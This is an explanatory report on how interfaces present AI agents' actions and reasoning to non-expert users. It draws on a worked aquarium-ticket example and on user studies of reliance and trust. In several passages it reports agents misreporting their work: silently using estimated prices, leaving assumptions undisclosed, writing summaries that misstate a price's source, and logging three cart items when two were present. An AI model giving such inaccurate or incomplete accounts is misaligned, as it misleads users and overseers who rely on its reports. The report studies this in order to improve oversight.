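# Interfaces that explain AI behaviour to non-expert end users

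## What an AI system shows its users and what it leaves out

Interfaces that explain AI behaviour are the parts of a product that tell its user what an AI system did and why. They matter most to lay users, people who use an AI system without training in machine learning or programming. When a lay user asks for a price comparison, the system returns a number. The product may also list the pages the system visited or show some of the text it produced along the way, or it may show only the number. The user has to judge from that display whether the number is reliable.

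An AI system is built around a model, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines as a computer program, often produced by learning from data, that turns inputs into outputs. The models discussed here are mostly language models, which take in text and produce text. A language model alone can write about ticket prices but cannot look them up. Looking them up requires an agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as a browser or a code runner. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, describe an agent's operation as a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The model does the planning, and the software around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into actions and the outcomes back into text. They also caution that saying an agent "plans" means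 only that its output looks like what a person would produce when planning, and that words such as "assume" and "estimate" should be read the same way.

The model acts through tool calls. In a tool call, as *OpaqueToolsBench* (2026) sets out, the model writes the name of a function and the values to feed it, the surrounding system runs the function, and the result joins the text that the model reads next. A call might name a function for opening web pages and supply the address of a ticket page. A step is one round of this. In the notation of *HyperTool* (2026), a paper on tool-using agents, the record before step *t* is *h*ₜ, the action is *a*ₜ and what comes back is *o*ₜ, so that

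*h*ₜ₊₁ = *h*ₜ ∪ {(*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)}.

The record starts with the user's request and grows by one pair at every step. After a few minutes of browsing, it can be far longer than users want to read.

### The aquarium task

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that shows what such a record holds and what a user might miss in it. The task, used in studies at Microsoft Research, was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save with annual passes instead of daily tickets if they visited the Seattle Aquarium four times in a year. The agent was Magentic-UI, a research prototype that Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025, *Magentic-UI*) built to browse the web, run code and handle files while a person watches or steps in.

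The arithmetic is easy. Let *a* be the price of an adult day ticket, *y* the price of a youth ticket and *M* the yearly cost of the passes. The two-year-old gets in free. The family saves

*S* = 4 × (2*a* + *y*) − *M*.

A one-dollar error in *y* changes the answer by four dollars, and a one-dollar error in *a* changes it by eight.

Finding the prices is harder. The Seattle Aquarium's *Plan Your Visit* page lists reduced prices for ages 4 to 12 and free entry for younger children, but gives no amounts for adults or youth. Those are in a calendar on the ticket page because, according to the aquarium's answers to common questions, prices vary with the date and how early one buys. Washington residents pay a separate price if the adults bring photo ID. So *a* and *y* depend on when the family visits, when it buys tickets and where it lives.

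The agent made these decisions without consulting the family. In six of the twelve runs that reached an answer, it could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Its assumption about whether the family lived in Washington depended on the layout of the website. On the aquarium's site, where visitors see the non-resident price unless they tick a box to claim residency, it consistently assumed that the family lived outside the state. On the Seattle Children's Museum's site, which displays all its prices on one page, it consistently assumed that they lived in Washington.

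A longer search could have found the youth price, which the aquarium publishes, but no search could have found where the family lives, so the agent had to ask or assume. An assumption here is a choice the agent made that the user did not specify and that affects the result. This small task involves more assumptions than one would expect, and even *M* depends on one. In November 2026, the Seattle Aquarium's *Membership* page listed a Family membership at $249 a year, covering two adults and up to six children, and a Dual Plus membership at $199, covering two adults and one free guest per visit. Since the toddler needs no ticket, the five-year-old could apparently come in as the guest, and the family would save another $50. It is sensible for an agent to choose the Family membership when the user asks for "passes for my family", but that choice may cost the family more than it needs to spend.

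### What each record of the run would contain

The following run is hypothetical. The $249 is the aquarium's real price, but the adult price of $40, the youth price of $30 and all the quoted lines are invented.

The final answer is the result the agent returns. Here it might read, "You would save $191 a year with annual passes." It leaves out both the estimate and the assumption about residency. If the agent had added a sentence about the missing price, the answer alone would have warned the family. Without that sentence, they cannot tell whether the answer rests on three published prices or on a guess.

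The execution trace records the agent's actions in order, with the result of each. For this run, it might look like this.

| Step (illustration) | Action | What came back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Open the aquarium's membership page | "Family, $249 per year" |
| 2 | Open the page on planning a visit | "Reduced price for youth", no amount |
| 3 | Open the ticket calendar, pick a Saturday in June | "Adult, $40" |
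| 4 | Search the web for the youth ticket price | Ten links, none with a current price |
| 5 | Calculate 4 × (2 × 40 + 30) − 249 | 191 |

The trace shows the estimate only indirectly. The figure 30 first appears in step 5, in the agent's input to the calculator, and no earlier step returned it. To notice this, a reader has to match each number in the calculation to the step that produced it. The assumption about residency is even harder to find. The agent left a box empty, which is not an action, so the trace has no line for it. A screenshot from step 3 might show the empty box to a reader who already knew to look for it.

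*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of search into a method. The method breaks the user's goal into requirements, conditions that must hold for the task to count as done, and sorts the evidence for each by origin. Internal evidence is what the agent wrote, including its notes and the inputs to its tools, and external evidence is what the tools returned. If the agent treats a requirement as settled, the method labels it "ungrounded" when there is no evidence of either kind and "self grounded" when there is only internal evidence. The $30 could well be labelled self grounded, because the agent typed it into the calculator. The method counts that label as a case where behaviour and evidence agree, which seems too lenient for a price that only the aquarium can set. The split between internal and external evidence is the useful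 part, because it separates numbers the agent read from numbers it supplied.

The meaning of "trace" varies. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use it for everything an interface displays about a run, including the plan, action descriptions, summaries and screenshots. The narrower sense is more convenient here because these elements can contradict each other.

The reasoning trace, often called the chain of thought, is the text that a model generates before its answer. An agent may produce some before every action. Between steps 4 and 5 it might contain: "I can't find the youth price. Youth tickets are often about three quarters of the adult price, so I'll use $30." No other record would show the estimate so plainly, and this one includes the rule of thumb behind it. But the model might equally have written only "Youth: $30" and gone on to the sum. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From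 Features to Actions*, point out that such text is self-reported and can differ from what drove the behaviour. They recommend tying each stated intention to the matching action and its result. That check would be easy in the aquarium run, where step 2 would contradict a reasoning trace that contained "the site lists youth tickets at $30".

A summary is a shorter account of an execution trace or a reasoning trace. Magentic-UI displays its plan as a series of steps with several actions under each, and collapses the actions once a step is complete, so a user who comes back later sees mostly summaries. A summary of the aquarium run could read, "Compared four visits at daily prices with a family membership, using prices from the aquarium's website." Another of about the same length could read, "Used the aquarium's adult and membership prices; found no youth price, so $30 is an estimate." The first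 is wrong about the source of one of the three prices and gives the reader no reason to look further, which arguably makes it worse than no summary. A summary that the agent writes of its own work is a self-report, and the family then depends on the agent for both the work and the account of it.

Provenance is the recorded origin of a claim, an action or a file. In this answer, the $249 would be traced to the membership page and the $40 to the ticket calendar on a particular date, but the $30 is the agent's estimate and has no source page. A display that required a source for every number would reveal this, with either a blank space or the label "agent's estimate". If the product only attaches links to sentences, it might hide the estimate. It could link the sentence about youth tickets to the page on planning a visit, which mentions a reduced youth price, and a user who looked at that page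 quickly might be satisfied.

A price can also come from a real source but not apply to the user. The Seattle Aquarium's *Hours, Discounts, Groups* page lists youth prices of $16 for the dependents of Microsoft employees with a particular card and $5 for Washington residents on certain benefit programmes. If the agent had used the $16 price, the family would have read that it saves $135, and every number could have been traced to the aquarium's own website, leaving no visible gap. Only someone who opened the page and read the conditions around the price would have caught the error.

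Which of these records a user can open depends on the product. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed traces of their actions and visible reasoning. Another six showed a summary of the reasoning but no detailed record of the tool calls. For many business products, the public documents left it unclear whether anyone could monitor an individual run. If the family's product showed only a summary of the reasoning, they would learn of the estimated price only if the summary included it.

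### From explaining a prediction to explaining a sequence of actions

For most of the past decade, according to Chaduvula and colleagues, research on explaining AI dealt with fairly simple systems, which take an input *x* and return a single output *y* = *f*(*x*). For example, a bank's model might read a loan application and predict whether the applicant will repay. The best-known methods explain such a prediction by weighting the features of the input. LIME fits a simple model that imitates the complicated one for inputs close to the one being explained. SHAP divides the prediction among the features, attributing part of it to income, for example, and part to existing debts. Saliency maps do something similar for images by marking the regions that most influenced the output. All of these methods address which parts of the input led to the output, which is a reasonable question to ask about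 a loan decision.

An agent's behaviour is a trajectory instead, which Chaduvula and colleagues write as

*τ* = (*s*₀, *a*₀, *o*₀, *s*₁, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *s*_T),

where *s* is the agent's internal state at each step, *a* its action and *o* what it observed. Success or failure belongs to the whole sequence. Take the moment at which the model wrote 30. Feature weights for that one output might point to the child's age and the adult price of $40, and they would probably be right. They would not tell the family that the agent had stopped looking for the real price one step earlier. The questions that matter for an agent are of that sort: why it chose one tool over another, why it dropped a line of search, how an early error travelled into the result. Chaduvula and colleagues do not discard the older methods. Weights for a single step can still inform, in their view, if they come with the actions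 that were open to the agent, the state it was in and some way of joining the steps into one account.

An execution trace shows that the agent used $30, but not what inside the model produced 30 rather than 25. A reasoning trace offers only the model's own text about that choice. This hardly matters for the family, who need to know that the number was a guess, not how the model produced it, though other readers may need more.

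### Who reads the record

A lay user wants to know whether to rely on the $191 and what to check before paying for a membership. A developer, someone who builds or repairs the AI system, wants to find and fix the step where the search for the youth price failed. An expert inspector, such as a researcher, auditor or regulator who examines a system that others built or use, wants evidence of how often the agent fills gaps with estimates and whether it discloses them. Most existing tools for analysing execution traces serve debugging, monitoring and failure diagnosis, according to Vineis and colleagues, who know of no framework before their own for making an agent's decision process transparent to end users.

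## What it means to understand an AI system, and how understanding is measured

Suppose the family in the aquarium example reads everything the product displays about the run and concludes that they understand how the agent reached $191. "Understand" could mean four different things here, and researchers test for each differently.

| Sense of "understand" | How researchers test it | What the family might say |
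| --- | --- | --- |
| Feeling that one understands | Ask for a rating, often from 1 to 7 | "I see how it got that." |
| Being able to restate the explanation | Ask for a description in the person's own words | "It compared four visits with a family pass." |
| Being able to predict the system | Show a new case and ask what the system will do | "If the zoo hides its child price, it will guess that too." |
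| Being able to tell right outputs from wrong ones | Mix right and wrong answers and ask which to accept | "The youth price is a guess, so $191 may be wrong." |

Having one of these does not guarantee having the next. For example, people may feel they understand how a zipper works, then become less confident in that understanding once they have to explain it in writing.

People can have an explanation in plain words and still fail to apply it. In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) asked 231 people to predict the next moves of a simulated car on a highway, before and after they received the rules that the car followed. Everyone received the same rules, either as a paragraph, as simplified text, as program code or as a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action.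 People who received the paragraph or the simplified text predicted fewer moves correctly than people who received the tree. Participants nonetheless rated the simplified text as more useful than the tree.

A user who can predict the agent's output may still not know whether it is right. Someone who has noticed that the agent prices youth tickets at three quarters of the adult price can predict that it will use $30, but the aquarium may charge something else. If it does, a parent who bought a youth ticket last week can reject the $30 figure without knowing anything about the agent or being able to predict its output.

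People predict what a system will do using a mental model, a working idea of how it behaves. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes functional mental models, which are enough to use a thing, from structural ones, which cover how and why it works. Someone who believes that a computer keeps what they type only after they press "save" can predict that switching it off will lose unsaved work, without knowing anything about memory chips. People may confuse the two, according to *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, partly because "How does this work?" can be a request for either. For the family, a functional model as crude as "it guesses when it can't find a price" would be more useful than a good account of how language models produce numbers.

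### Felt and actual understanding

The best-known evidence that people can overestimate how well they understand something comes from outside AI research. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), as described in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, asked people to rate how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, an effect Rozenblit and Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found the illusion again for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total.

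In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for the same illusion in people who read explanations from an AI system. Their participants played private lenders on a fictional loan platform. A model predicted each borrower's risk of default, and a table shaded each fact about the borrower by how far it had pushed the prediction up or down, as calculated with SHAP. In the larger of two studies, 107 people recruited online rated their understanding of the model five times on a scale from 1 to 7.

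| Stage | Mean rating |
| --- | --- |
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 |
| After seeing the explanations | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 |
| After a test of eight predictions | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.64 |

On the test, participants had to place each of six borrowers in one of five risk bands and twice pick the riskiest or safest of three. They averaged 2.66 correct answers, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something, though much less than their ratings implied. Neither writing an explanation nor taking the test significantly reduced their confidence. Only seeing their results did, and average confidence then fell below its level before anyone saw an explanation.

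In the other study, 40 people worked with a moderator present and spent longer on the writing. The writing alone lowered their average from 4.60 to 3.95. Most people using a product have neither a moderator nor a marked test, so a family that buys the wrong membership may never find out. A company that surveys users just after they read an explanation is therefore likely to measure their feeling of understanding near its peak.

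The loan model was simple by current standards, with 100 small decision trees voting on the outcome based on seven facts about each borrower. The study's findings about people are still useful, and there is little reason to expect that a longer and more fluent explanation would make people more modest about their understanding. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* offers a plausible conjecture to the contrary, that people may feel they know whatever a search engine or an AI could easily supply, and that this illusion will grow as access gets easier.

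### What people want from an explanation

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to each other. Miller criticised researchers in explainable AI for relying mostly on their own intuitions about good explanations, although the people who know a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a lay user.

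One of Miller's main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. A different foil can require a different explanation, even for the same image. In an invented dialogue, a user asks a program why it labelled an image as a spider instead of a beetle, and the program answers that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. When the user asks why it is not an octopus, the number of legs doesn't explain the choice, so the program answers that it classifies only arthropods.

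A contrastive question can also be easier to answer. Drawing on the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller and colleagues (2017) note in *Explainable AI* that the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the event. If the family asks why it would save $191 and not $135, the whole answer is that the agent used a youth ticket price of $30 instead of the $16 discount price. If it asks why the agent chose the Family membership over the cheaper Dual Plus, the answer explains a different decision. But users can only ask about alternatives they know of, so the product would have to mention Dual Plus to a family that had never heard of it.

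Miller also found that explanations are selective. People rarely expect a complete list of causes; they pick one or two, and their biases affect the choice. The spider and the beetle differ in four of the features that the program considers, but an answer that mentions only the legs is satisfying. Explanations of an agent's work have to be selective because the record is so long, but leaving things out can hide errors, as when a summary of the aquarium run omits the estimate.

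Finally, explanations are part of a conversation. The explainer takes account of what the other person already believes, and the other person can ask for more. The designer of a static display has to guess what its readers know. Miller adds that causes satisfy people more than probabilities do. "I found no youth price, so I estimated one" is a better explanation of the $30 than "Youth tickets usually cost about three quarters of the adult price."

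Miller's account describes the explanations people seek and accept, but these do not necessarily protect them from mistakes. An explanation can have the right form but no content, as in "The agent used this price because it was the most suitable one." *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, reports that the presence of an explanation can increase trust regardless of the explanation's quality. According to Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that people who saw language model answers one at a time trusted those with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may therefore earn as much trust as a faithful one, at least when readers have nothing to compare it with.

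### Soundness and completeness

Kulesza and colleagues borrowed two terms from logic to describe how faithful an explanation is to a system. Soundness is the extent to which each part of the explanation is true of the system, and completeness is the extent to which the explanation covers all of the system. A summary of the aquarium run is unsound if it says the youth price came from the aquarium's website. A summary that correctly calls the price an estimate and omits the assumption about where the family lives is sound but incomplete.

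Their experiment varied the two separately. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to songs chosen by a music recommender, which found listeners with similar tastes and then used 100 decision trees to pick songs. After each song, a researcher asked why the system had chosen it. Participants had explanations on paper, in one of four versions:

| Version | What the explanations contained | Result |
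| --- | --- | --- |
| High soundness, high completeness | Samples of the real decision trees, plus an overview of the whole process | Three of the four best scores for understanding |
| Medium on both | One simplified tree and no overview | Most scores near the bottom |
| High soundness, low completeness | Samples of the real trees, few similar listeners and no overview | Scores among the worst |
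| Low soundness, high completeness | A single feature, such as loudness, as the reason for each song, plus the overview | Second-best average score, but the three lowest ratings for trust |

Kulesza and colleagues had expected the medium version to be the best compromise, but they concluded that completeness mattered more than soundness, and that designers who must simplify should sacrifice soundness first. Detailed explanations of each song seemed to draw attention away from the rest. People who received the real trees looked at the overview about half as often as those who received a single feature. But oversimplifying also caused confusion, as one participant could not see why the explanations kept mentioning loudness and nothing else.

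Each group had only four or five people, so these results are suggestive at best. The score was the number of correct statements people made about the system minus the number of incorrect ones, so it measured whether they could describe the recommender, not whether they could predict it or spot a bad recommendation. The advice to give up soundness first also suits a music recommender better than an agent. A listener loses nothing when the explanation for a song exaggerates the role of loudness, but a summary that gives the wrong origin for a price deprives the family of the one clue it needed.

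Every participant also assumed at some point that the system used information it did not have, such as the singer's tone of voice, even though they all had a complete list of what it used. People fill gaps in an explanation by assuming that the system did what a sensible person would have done. A family might likewise assume that the agent had checked where they live.

### Measuring reliance

Whether a user can tell right answers from wrong ones shows up in what the user accepts. Let *R* be the number of right answers a user sees and *W* the number of wrong ones. Let *r* be the number of right answers the user accepts and *w* the number of wrong answers the user accepts. Then:

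- appropriate reliance = (*r* + *W* − *w*) / (*R* + *W*), the share of all answers that the user handles correctly, by accepting a right one or rejecting a wrong one;
- overreliance = *w* / *W*, the share of wrong answers that the user accepts;
- underreliance = (*R* − *r*) / *R*, the share of right answers that the user rejects;
- false trust rate = *w* / (*r* + *w*), the share of accepted answers that are wrong.

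The overreliance formula follows *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The false trust rate comes from Palod and colleagues, who used it to compare reasoning traces with other kinds of explanation. The two measures are easy to confuse because both count the wrong answers a user accepted, but they divide that count by different totals and can differ widely for the same user.

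A hypothetical user sees 100 answers, 50 of them wrong. Without explanations, the user accepts 30 of the right answers and 20 of the wrong ones. When the product adds a persuasive explanation to every answer, the user accepts 10 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. The last two columns apply the same acceptance rates to a better system, which gets only 10 of 100 answers wrong.

| Measure | 50 wrong, no explanation | 50 wrong, with explanation | 10 wrong, no explanation | 10 wrong, with explanation |
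| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted | 30 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 54 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Appropriate reliance | 60% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| Overreliance | 40% | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Underreliance | 40% | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| False trust rate | 40% | 43% | 7% | 8% |

When half the answers are wrong, the explanation makes the user more trusting but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The user accepts ten more right answers and ten more wrong ones, so appropriate reliance stays at 60%. The false trust rate hardly changes, but overreliance rises by half. If a study reported only how many right answers people accepted, the explanation would appear to help.

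With the better system, appropriate reliance rises by 16 points, although the user is no better at telling right answers from wrong ones and still accepts right answers at a rate 20 points higher than wrong ones. The gain comes entirely from trusting a mostly accurate system more. Fok and Weld, and Vasconcelos and colleagues, raise this problem with older experiments in which people did better with explanations but the AI was far more accurate than the people. The explanations may simply have persuaded people to accept the AI's answers.

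A user who rejects everything except one obviously right answer has a false trust rate of zero but gets almost no use from the product. No single number is enough, so a study should at least report separately how often users accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

Fok and Weld have a deeper objection to how most researchers define appropriate reliance. Suppose an AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, following the advice was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, even though nobody could have told the applications apart. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the person's strategy, which is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's advice when the AI can be expected to do better than they would. This seems fairer to the user but harder to apply, since a lay user seldom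 knows how accurate the AI is at the task.

Fok and Weld point out that rejecting a wrong answer does not produce a right one. In their example, an AI is right 10% of the time, and two people can both recognise perfectly when it is. Working alone, one of them is right 80% of the time and the other 50%. Both have perfect appropriate reliance, but with the AI they get 82% and 55% of the answers right. Fok and Weld would therefore rather measure how well the person and the AI do together than how appropriately the person relies on the AI.

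### The cost of checking

It is tempting to blame overreliance on laziness or bias. Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a kinder explanation, in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In a simplified form, checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is what the user loses by accepting a wrong answer and *c* is the cost of checking, all as the user sees them. If the family thinks there is one chance in ten that a mistake will cost it $50, a check is worth $5. It would be quite reasonable not to spend half an hour on an execution trace for that. If the display marks the $30 as an estimate, a check might take a minute. An explanation can also work on the other side of the inequality, by making *p* seem smaller than it is. Then the user checks less, and the answers are no better.

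Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, and whenever the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. It reduced overreliance in the largest maze, a 50 by 50 grid that took real effort to solve alone. People accepted more wrong answers when, instead of the highlighted path, they got a list of directions such as "left, up, right" that they had to trace through the maze themselves. Raising the bonus for each correct answer from one cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. In the last study, people put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.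 These results are more consistent with people weighing effort against benefit than with a fixed tendency to trust machines.

The written directions led to about as much overreliance as no explanation at all, which is also evidence against the idea that any explanation will raise trust. An explanation that is too tedious to use may have no effect.

In an exploratory version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, and the result makes explanations look somewhat more effective than they are, because every error in these mazes was visible and a program that can colour the illegal part of a path has already found the mistake. Software could flag some agent errors in a similar way, such as the figure 30 appearing in none of the pages that the agent opened, but it could not so easily flag that the family lives in Washington.

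Fok and Weld argue more generally that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they help people verify the answer. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. Most explanations in the research they review do not make the answer easy to check. If a program wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, the reader learns what influenced the program but must still read the whole review to discover that the critic hated the film. By contrast, a highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify an answer about where Einstein was born.

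Fok and Weld's review covers 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanation allowed people to verify the answer in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. There was no such gain in 21 of the other tasks. The remaining three showed a gain, but people did as well with only the AI's answer and its confidence score. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the tasks themselves after the results had been published, and "allows verification" leaves some room for judgement.

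Whether an explanation helps a user verify an answer also depends on the question. Fok and Weld imagine a maze with three exits, where the task is to find the nearest. They predict that showing the best path to each exit would help, but showing the path to only one would not, because the user would still have to work out the other two. Similarly, in the aquarium task, a link to the $249 price lets the user check what the Family membership costs, but not whether it is the cheapest pass for this family. To check that, the user would need to see the price and conditions of every pass that might suit the family.

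More recent work with language models supports the same conclusion. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Sources and inconsistencies both give a reader something to check. Bo and colleagues, also in 2025, tested several ways of discouraging people from relying on a language model's advice. These reduced overreliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.

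Fok and Weld's most contestable claim is that an explanation's faithfulness hardly matters for a single decision. They argue that a justification the AI made up afterwards is good enough if it lets the user confirm the answer. This is convincing for a maze or a sum, where the user can check the result without knowing how the AI found it, but less so for an agent that takes actions. If an agent reports that it cancelled a hotel booking, the user may have only the record of that action to check, and the check is worthless if the record is unfaithful. Fok and Weld also accept that faithful explanations may help people learn over time what an AI can do, which matters more to someone who gives the same agent a new task every day than to a study participant who sees it once.

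## Execution traces: showing what an agent did

An execution trace, the ordered record of an agent's actions and their results, has the following form for a run of *n* steps:

*E* = ((*a*₁, *o*₁), (*a*₂, *o*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *o*ₙ), *y*),

where *a*ᵢ is the tool the agent used at step *i* together with the values it fed in, *o*ᵢ is what the tool returned, and *y* is the final answer. If a page fails to load, the error message is the *o*ᵢ for that step. Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026), in *HANSEL*, a paper on checking the work of web agents, record two more things at each step: the address of the page and the model's reasoning about what to do next. The address is useful, but the reasoning belongs in a reasoning trace, because the model writes it. Software outside the model can log actions and results without relying on the model's account of them.

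In the aquarium run, the trace can show that the agent opened the ticket calendar, that the calendar listed a price of $40, and that the agent typed 30 into its calculation. If the record is complete, it can also show that the agent never opened a particular page. It cannot show why the agent gave up on the youth price after one search. An agent can also open a page without taking in everything on it. In one task that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used, the agent had to collect tuna appetizers from a cooking website. Most failures happened because the agent didn't scroll down to the appetizer section, although its heading was on the screen, and a list of the pages visited would not have revealed the problem.

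A log line that describes an action in words is also the agent's own report, even when it appears in a list that looks like an automatic record. In the same set of studies, a participant ordering a pizza added garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. A copy of the cart page after the last click would have shown the actual contents.

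Complete traces are long, and most of their steps don't help someone check the answer. Zhang and colleagues labelled every step that a person would need to trace or verify the answer in 96 runs by web agents. The average run had about 12 steps, and 3 of them were needed. The rest were homepages, scrolling, blocked pages, failed attempts and abandoned searches.

### Ways to display a finished run

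The most common display is a step list, which describes each action in a line or two and often groups them under the steps of a plan, as in Magentic-UI. Mozannar and colleagues give the example of an employee who has the agent book a shuttle and then reviews its actions to confirm that it booked the right one. Annotated screenshots show the pages as the agent encountered them, with the relevant part highlighted. They can stand alone but usually accompany another display.

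Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three alternatives to the step list. Clicking on any of them opens annotated screenshots. The first is a flowchart, with a box for each important action and arrows showing the order. The second is a short text that gives the answer and explains how the agent reached it, with underlined phrases that link to the evidence. The third is a checklist of requirements and assumptions, which leaves out the order of events and focuses on whether the result meets the user's needs.

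A flowchart of the hypothetical aquarium run might read:

> Find membership price → Check youth discount → Find adult ticket price → Search for youth ticket price → Calculate savings → **$191**

Every box contains something a sensible person would do. The flowchart would look the same if the search for the youth price had succeeded, so the family would have to click the fourth box to learn that it failed.

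A checklist for the same run could contain these entries:

| Entry | Status | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement: find the yearly price of a pass | Met | Membership page, $249 |
| Requirement: find the adult ticket price | Met | Ticket calendar, $40 |
| Requirement: find the youth ticket price | Unknown | No page gave one; the agent used $30 |
| Requirement: count four visits | Met | Calculation |
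| Assumption: the family lives outside Washington | | Residency box left empty |
| Assumption: the family visits on Saturdays in June | | Date chosen in the calendar |
| Assumption: the family wants the Family membership | | Dual Plus costs $50 less |

The checklist makes the missing price hard to overlook and gives the empty residency box its own line. But a person or program has to fill it in correctly. In the studies, the researchers did this by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was wrong. If the agent had reported $30 as the aquarium's published price, they would have marked that requirement "met" too.

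### What people miss in a step list

The first of the three studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues looked at how people use Magentic-UI's ordinary display. The 12 participants worked at a large technology company and knew about agents but had not used Magentic-UI. Each ran three tasks at once, to imitate someone who leaves an agent working and comes back later. They could edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and try again.

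| Task | Completed attempts | Wrong results |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Put a Hawaiian pizza from a particular restaurant in the cart | 9 | 1 |
| Save all the tuna appetizers on a cooking site to a file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out the savings from annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

These figures measure how the person and the agent performed together. A better agent would have produced fewer wrong results with the same display, and the researchers tested no other display for comparison. The number of people who noticed the errors is more informative. Of the six participants whose agent estimated the youth price, three noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer. Two participants noticed the assumption about residency, one because Magentic-UI happened to prompt them about it and the other because they were watching at the right moment. The researchers also scored generously, counting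 the agent's default choices as correct unless a participant had specified otherwise.

Participants found the text, plans and screenshots repetitive, and had trouble finding their place after a break. Many therefore looked mainly at the final answer, and some opened the details only if something in the answer seemed unlikely. A guessed price of $30 might not prompt them to check, because it seems plausible. One participant noticed that the agent had left the aquarium's official website but decided to trust it anyway.

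Even the participants who noticed the problem with ticket prices disagreed about how to fix it. The price varied from day to day, and some wanted the average, some the highest price, and others only weekend prices. The correct figure depended on what each participant wanted to know, so no display could have shown which one was correct.

### Why a reasonable process persuades

In the second study, 12 employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first, judged finished runs using the flowchart, the linked text and the checklist. Each display came with three questions of its own, two of which the agent had answered wrongly. Participants could say that the agent's answer was right, wrong or impossible to judge from the information available, and for some questions the researchers accepted the third option as correct. The full Magentic-UI trace was always available next to the new display. The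 counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers accepted | Average time per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Linked text | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 minutes |

The ranking is tentative. The flowchart and the checklist differ by six judgements, and since each display had its own questions, a single deceptive question could account for the whole gap. The checklist also took longest, and people may do better when they spend more time.

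The reasons participants gave are more convincing than the percentages. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the process seemed reasonable or logical, and one added that they could have followed a similar process themselves. People have some reason to trust a colleague who looks where they would have looked, but this tests only the plan. An agent can choose the right website and the right section and then misread a date or stop at the first page of results, and a display made of steps such as "check the directory" would look the same either way. One participant remarked that the flowchart could expose an error only if a whole step rested on a wrong assumption. A sensible plan also makes an error seem less likely, so a closer look seems less worth the effort.

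A much larger study found a similar problem with plans that people see before the agent acts. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights and making credit card payments. When people took part in the planning and execution, they could repair flawed plans and fix errors along the way. But taking part did not make their trust match the quality of the results, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled them into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

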